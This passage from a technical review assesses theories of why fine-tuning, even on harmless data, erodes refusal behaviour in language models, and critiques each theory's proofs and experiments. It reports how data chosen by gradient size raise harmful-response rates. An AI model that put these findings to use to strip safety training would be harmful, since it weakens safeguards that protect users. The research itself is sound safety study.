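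The theorem supports these findings less than it appears to. The paper defines $C_i$ so that a higher value means better compression, but then interprets a higher value as worse. Under the paper's definition, the theorem's positive derivatives would mean that new data improve the model's fit to both old datasets. In the proof, the effect on the safety data also shrinks as $1/k$, so a given amount of new data should disturb safety behaviour less in a model with more pretraining. This is the opposite of the TinyLlama result. Only the ratio between the effects on the two old datasets grows with $k$.

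The idea of a pull towards pretraining can still be tested without the formula. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless Dolly examples, which were either those with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, or a random set. If elasticity is right, the models that lose the most safety should end up closest to their pretrained versions.

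| Model | Examples | Harmful-response rate, before → after | KL divergence, pretrained version | KL divergence, aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | largest gradients | 2.1% → 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random | 2.1% → 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | median gradients | 2.1% → 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | largest gradients | 3.2% → 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | random | 3.2% → 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
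| Llama 3.1 8B | median gradients | 3.2% → 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The ranking is as predicted in both models. But the comparison leaves out the divergence between the aligned and pretrained versions before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that any model moved back towards pretraining. The examples with the largest gradients were often short-answer tasks, which an aligned model would normally answer at greater length. The damage may come from this change in format, as it did when He and colleagues rewrote harmless answers as lists.

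The researchers also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pretrained ones. The large gradients did so only slightly more than the median gradients, and only in the last layer. In Llama's last feed-forward block, for example, the cosine was 0.104 for the large gradients and 0.102 for the median ones.

### Curvature

Training on algebra ought to leave refusal alone if refusal depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, because an unrelated update would hardly move the model along those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this protection lasts only for the first moments of training. Their paper, from February 2026, measures damage, $\Delta u$, as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. They assume that the aligned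 model already gives these answers with ideal probabilities. The damage then equals the KL divergence from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one on safety prompts, and for small changes it is

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's probabilities on those prompts are to a weight change in each direction. The sharpness that Guo and colleagues measured is the largest of these sensitivities for one block of weights.

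The theory has three conditions. $F$ must be large in only a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient $g$ must start out almost perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the path towards them. After training time $t$, roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^{*} = -t\,g+\frac{t^{2}}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^{3})$$

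where $\theta^*$ stands for the starting weights and $\nabla g$ for the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term has almost no effect on safety because $g$ avoids the sensitive directions. Movement along those directions therefore comes from the second term and grows as $t^2$. Damage grows as the square of that movement, which gives

$$\Delta u \gtrsim \frac{\gamma^{2}}{8}\,t^{4}$$

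with $\gamma$ as the strength of the bending towards the sensitive directions. If damage grows in proportion to this bound, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the data push against safety from the start, as harmful examples presumably do, movement grows as $t$ and damage as $t^2$, so doubling the time multiplies it by four.

The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. At $t=0.01$ it is 100 times larger if the constants are similar, so the lower bound gives no information about the early period it is meant to describe. The fourth power is still plausible, because if the first movement leaves the refusal probabilities exactly unchanged to first order, they change in proportion to $t^2$, and KL divergence grows roughly as the square of that change. But the paper allows a small initial overlap with the sensitive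 directions, which adds a $t^2$ term that dominates at first.

A harmful-response curve alone is not enough to test the theorem. In the six-step run on Llama 2, the rate had risen by 20.9 points after two steps and by 74.9 after four. That is a 3.6-fold increase, far short of the predicted 16-fold, but a 16-fold increase would have taken the rate past 300%. The theorem is about log-probabilities, which can keep falling after the rate has levelled off. The run also used harmful data, which probably break the condition that training starts out avoiding the sensitive directions. Converting the same rates to KL divergence, with each answer counted only as harmful or not harmful, gives a sevenfold increase instead.

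Springer and colleagues also estimated $F$ from gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominate, as the theory requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 directions with any effect, so some of this concentration was guaranteed.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven data sets. For each run they computed an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the final change in the weights. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical and financial advice than for most harmless data. The score failed on 100 Alpaca examples picked by the gradient method of He and colleagues, which raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5. This failure is serious because the theory is meant to explain how harmless-looking data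 do damage. The score also didn't track harmfulness under LoRA, and the researchers never measured $\gamma$ or plotted damage against time.

Existing studies of training on harmless data differ on whether safety declines faster early or later. Wang and colleagues saw safety scores fall slowly and then quickly in most of their runs, which looks like a delayed onset. Fang and colleagues found that most of the rise in Llama 3's harmful answers came in the first half of training. Neither study measured the log-probability of refusals.

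### Gradient concentration

Where the curvature theory looks at directions in the weights, a theory from November 2025 looks at positions in the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, try to explain why safety training changes mainly the first few tokens. The training loss is a sum with one term per token:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log P(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\Big],\qquad G(j)=\Big\|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log P(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})\Big\|$$

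Here $x$ is the request, $y_j$ is the token at position $j$ of the answer, $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $G(j)$ is the size of the gradient from token $j$. The researchers argue that $G(j)$ shrinks along the answer because later tokens depend on a longer context, which weakens the signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that handle them receive gradient from many terms of the sum. Safety training therefore changes the opening of the answer and leaves the rest close to what the pretrained model would produce, which the researchers call incomplete learning.

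The theory gives no formula for forgetting over training steps. It does imply that models should lose refusal quickly, since further training has to change only a few tokens, and that refusal should last longer if safety training extends to later tokens.

The KL divergence between aligned and pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B fits the first part of this account. On harmful requests, it fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to 0.5 later. But the paper defines $G(j)$ without reporting measured values, so the proposed cause is untested. A simpler explanation is that even a pretrained model can predict the rest of a refusal once it has begun, so later tokens have little loss left and produce small gradients regardless of context length.

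The paper's other indicator, base-favoured tokens, is harder to interpret. These are tokens that get a higher probability from the pretrained model than from the aligned model. Some must exist at every position where the two models differ, because probabilities add up to one. On harmful requests there were about 45 at the start of the answer and 35 later. If these tokens marked unfinished learning, the start of the answer would be the least finished part, contrary to the theory. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early count to competition between the old and new preferences.

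They also trained aligned models further to complete their safety training. The extra training penalised tokens that the pretrained model favoured after harmful openings, and taught the model to match token scores 20% further from the pretrained model's than its own were. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Dolly and tested them on AdvBench.

| Model | Harmful-response rate after Dolly, ordinary aligned model | With the extra training first |
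|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 4.7% |

The rate fell by roughly half or more in every model, as the theory predicts. But the extra training used 330 harmful requests, so these models also received more safety training than the ones they were compared with. A control that applied the same extra training only to the openings of answers would show whether training on the later tokens caused the drop.

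### From a weight update to the chance of refusing

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one step of SFT changes $S$, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and each token's score has its own separate weights. Then

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i p_i(a_i-b_i)\;-\;S\sum_i a_i^{2}\;+\;(1-S)\sum_i b_i^{2}\Big]$$

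The learning rate is $\eta$, and $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$ in the new training data. The probability of answer $i$ is $a_i$ among the model's aligned answers and $b_i$ among its non-aligned answers. The full version covers answers of any length and adds a matrix that describes how training on one token changes the scores of others. This version assumes that the pattern in the matrix stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

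The factor $S(1-S)$ is 0.0099 when the model refuses 99% of the time and 0.25 when it refuses half the time. The same push therefore moves the refusal rate about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 99%, so the rate falls slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again, as it did in the six-step run.

The first sum in the brackets is the effect of the data, which is positive if the training answers resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms are a rebound that exists even when the data have nothing to do with safety. SFT raises the probability of the training answers by lowering that of whatever the model currently writes, and this effect is strongest when the model always writes the same thing. The sum of $a_i^2$ is 1 for a model that always uses the same refusal and 0.1 for one that uses ten refusals equally often, so the pull away from refusing is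 ten times weaker for the second model.

To test this, the researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse the same harmful requests, each with one of four kinds of answer: one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, refusals written by another model, or those refusals rewritten in ten styles. They then fine-tuned each version on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. Compared at the same safety level, the models with more uniform refusals lost safety faster, even on Alpaca. This finding is useful to developers, but the starting models were pretrained models with only brief instruction training, much further from a finished chatbot than the aligned models in most forgetting studies.

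The paper also tests how much of the original safety training survives. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe ones until their safety rate was within half a point of its starting value. When they trained the models on the safe examples again, those with more of the original safety training relearned faster. Earlier relearning tests did not compare models that behave alike but have had different amounts of safety training.

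The probabilities also still reflected the earlier safety training. In one Gemma run, the tokens of safe answers had a geometric mean probability of about 25% in the pretrained model, 32% in the model with 128 steps of safety training and 35% in the one with 1,024, although all three now behaved equally unsafely. The comparison with the pretrained model is a little unfair, because the other two had also trained on unsafe answers to the same requests. The rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence that unsafe training had overridden the safety training without erasing it.

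### Observations that could separate the theories

According to all of these theories, harmless data can weaken refusal, and forgetting is fast because safety training secures only a small part of the model. The theories could all be partly true. For example, the general formula of Huang and colleagues gives most weight to tokens the model is likely to reach, usually early ones, so it is also consistent with shallow alignment.

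The theories disagree about the effect of more safety training. Ji and colleagues expect it to make the initial return faster, while Huang and colleagues found a rapid return to the starting level however long the safety training had lasted. Hsiung and colleagues found that larger safety sets left fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more safety training backfires. The theories also disagree about variety. Elasticity depends on the amount of safety data, so it can't explain why varied refusals outlast uniform ones written for the same requests.

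The shape of the forgetting curve on harmless data would test the curvature theory. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a constant push makes the log-odds of refusing fall linearly, while the refusal rate follows an S-shaped curve. If curvature is responsible, the log-odds should instead fall as $t^2$, barely moving at first. Hu and colleagues' measure, the gap between the scores for "I" and "Sure" as the first token, could distinguish the two. The learning rate would have to stay constant, because a gradual warm-up would also produce a slow start.

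Elasticity doesn't seem to explain why the order of the pretraining text matters. Lu and colleagues found that safety text placed last in a short extra stretch of pretraining slowed erosion more than the same text placed first. Elasticity depends only on the amount of data, so it predicts no difference. Gradient concentration doesn't explain the result either, since the models then went through the same refusal training. A lasting trace of earlier training, like the one Huang and colleagues measured, would fit better, but they say their assumption about stable interactions does not hold for pretraining. Curvature might account for the result if the late safety text changed how strongly new tasks bend towards the sensitive directions. Researchers could check this by estimating $\gamma$ for the web and safety copies of OLMo-2-1B, whose erosion is already known.

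None of the papers works out a prediction for RL with verifiable rewards. The curvature argument assumes only a smooth loss, so it should apply to RL in principle. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about where RL converges doesn't provide such a prediction, because it covers only the new task's prompts.
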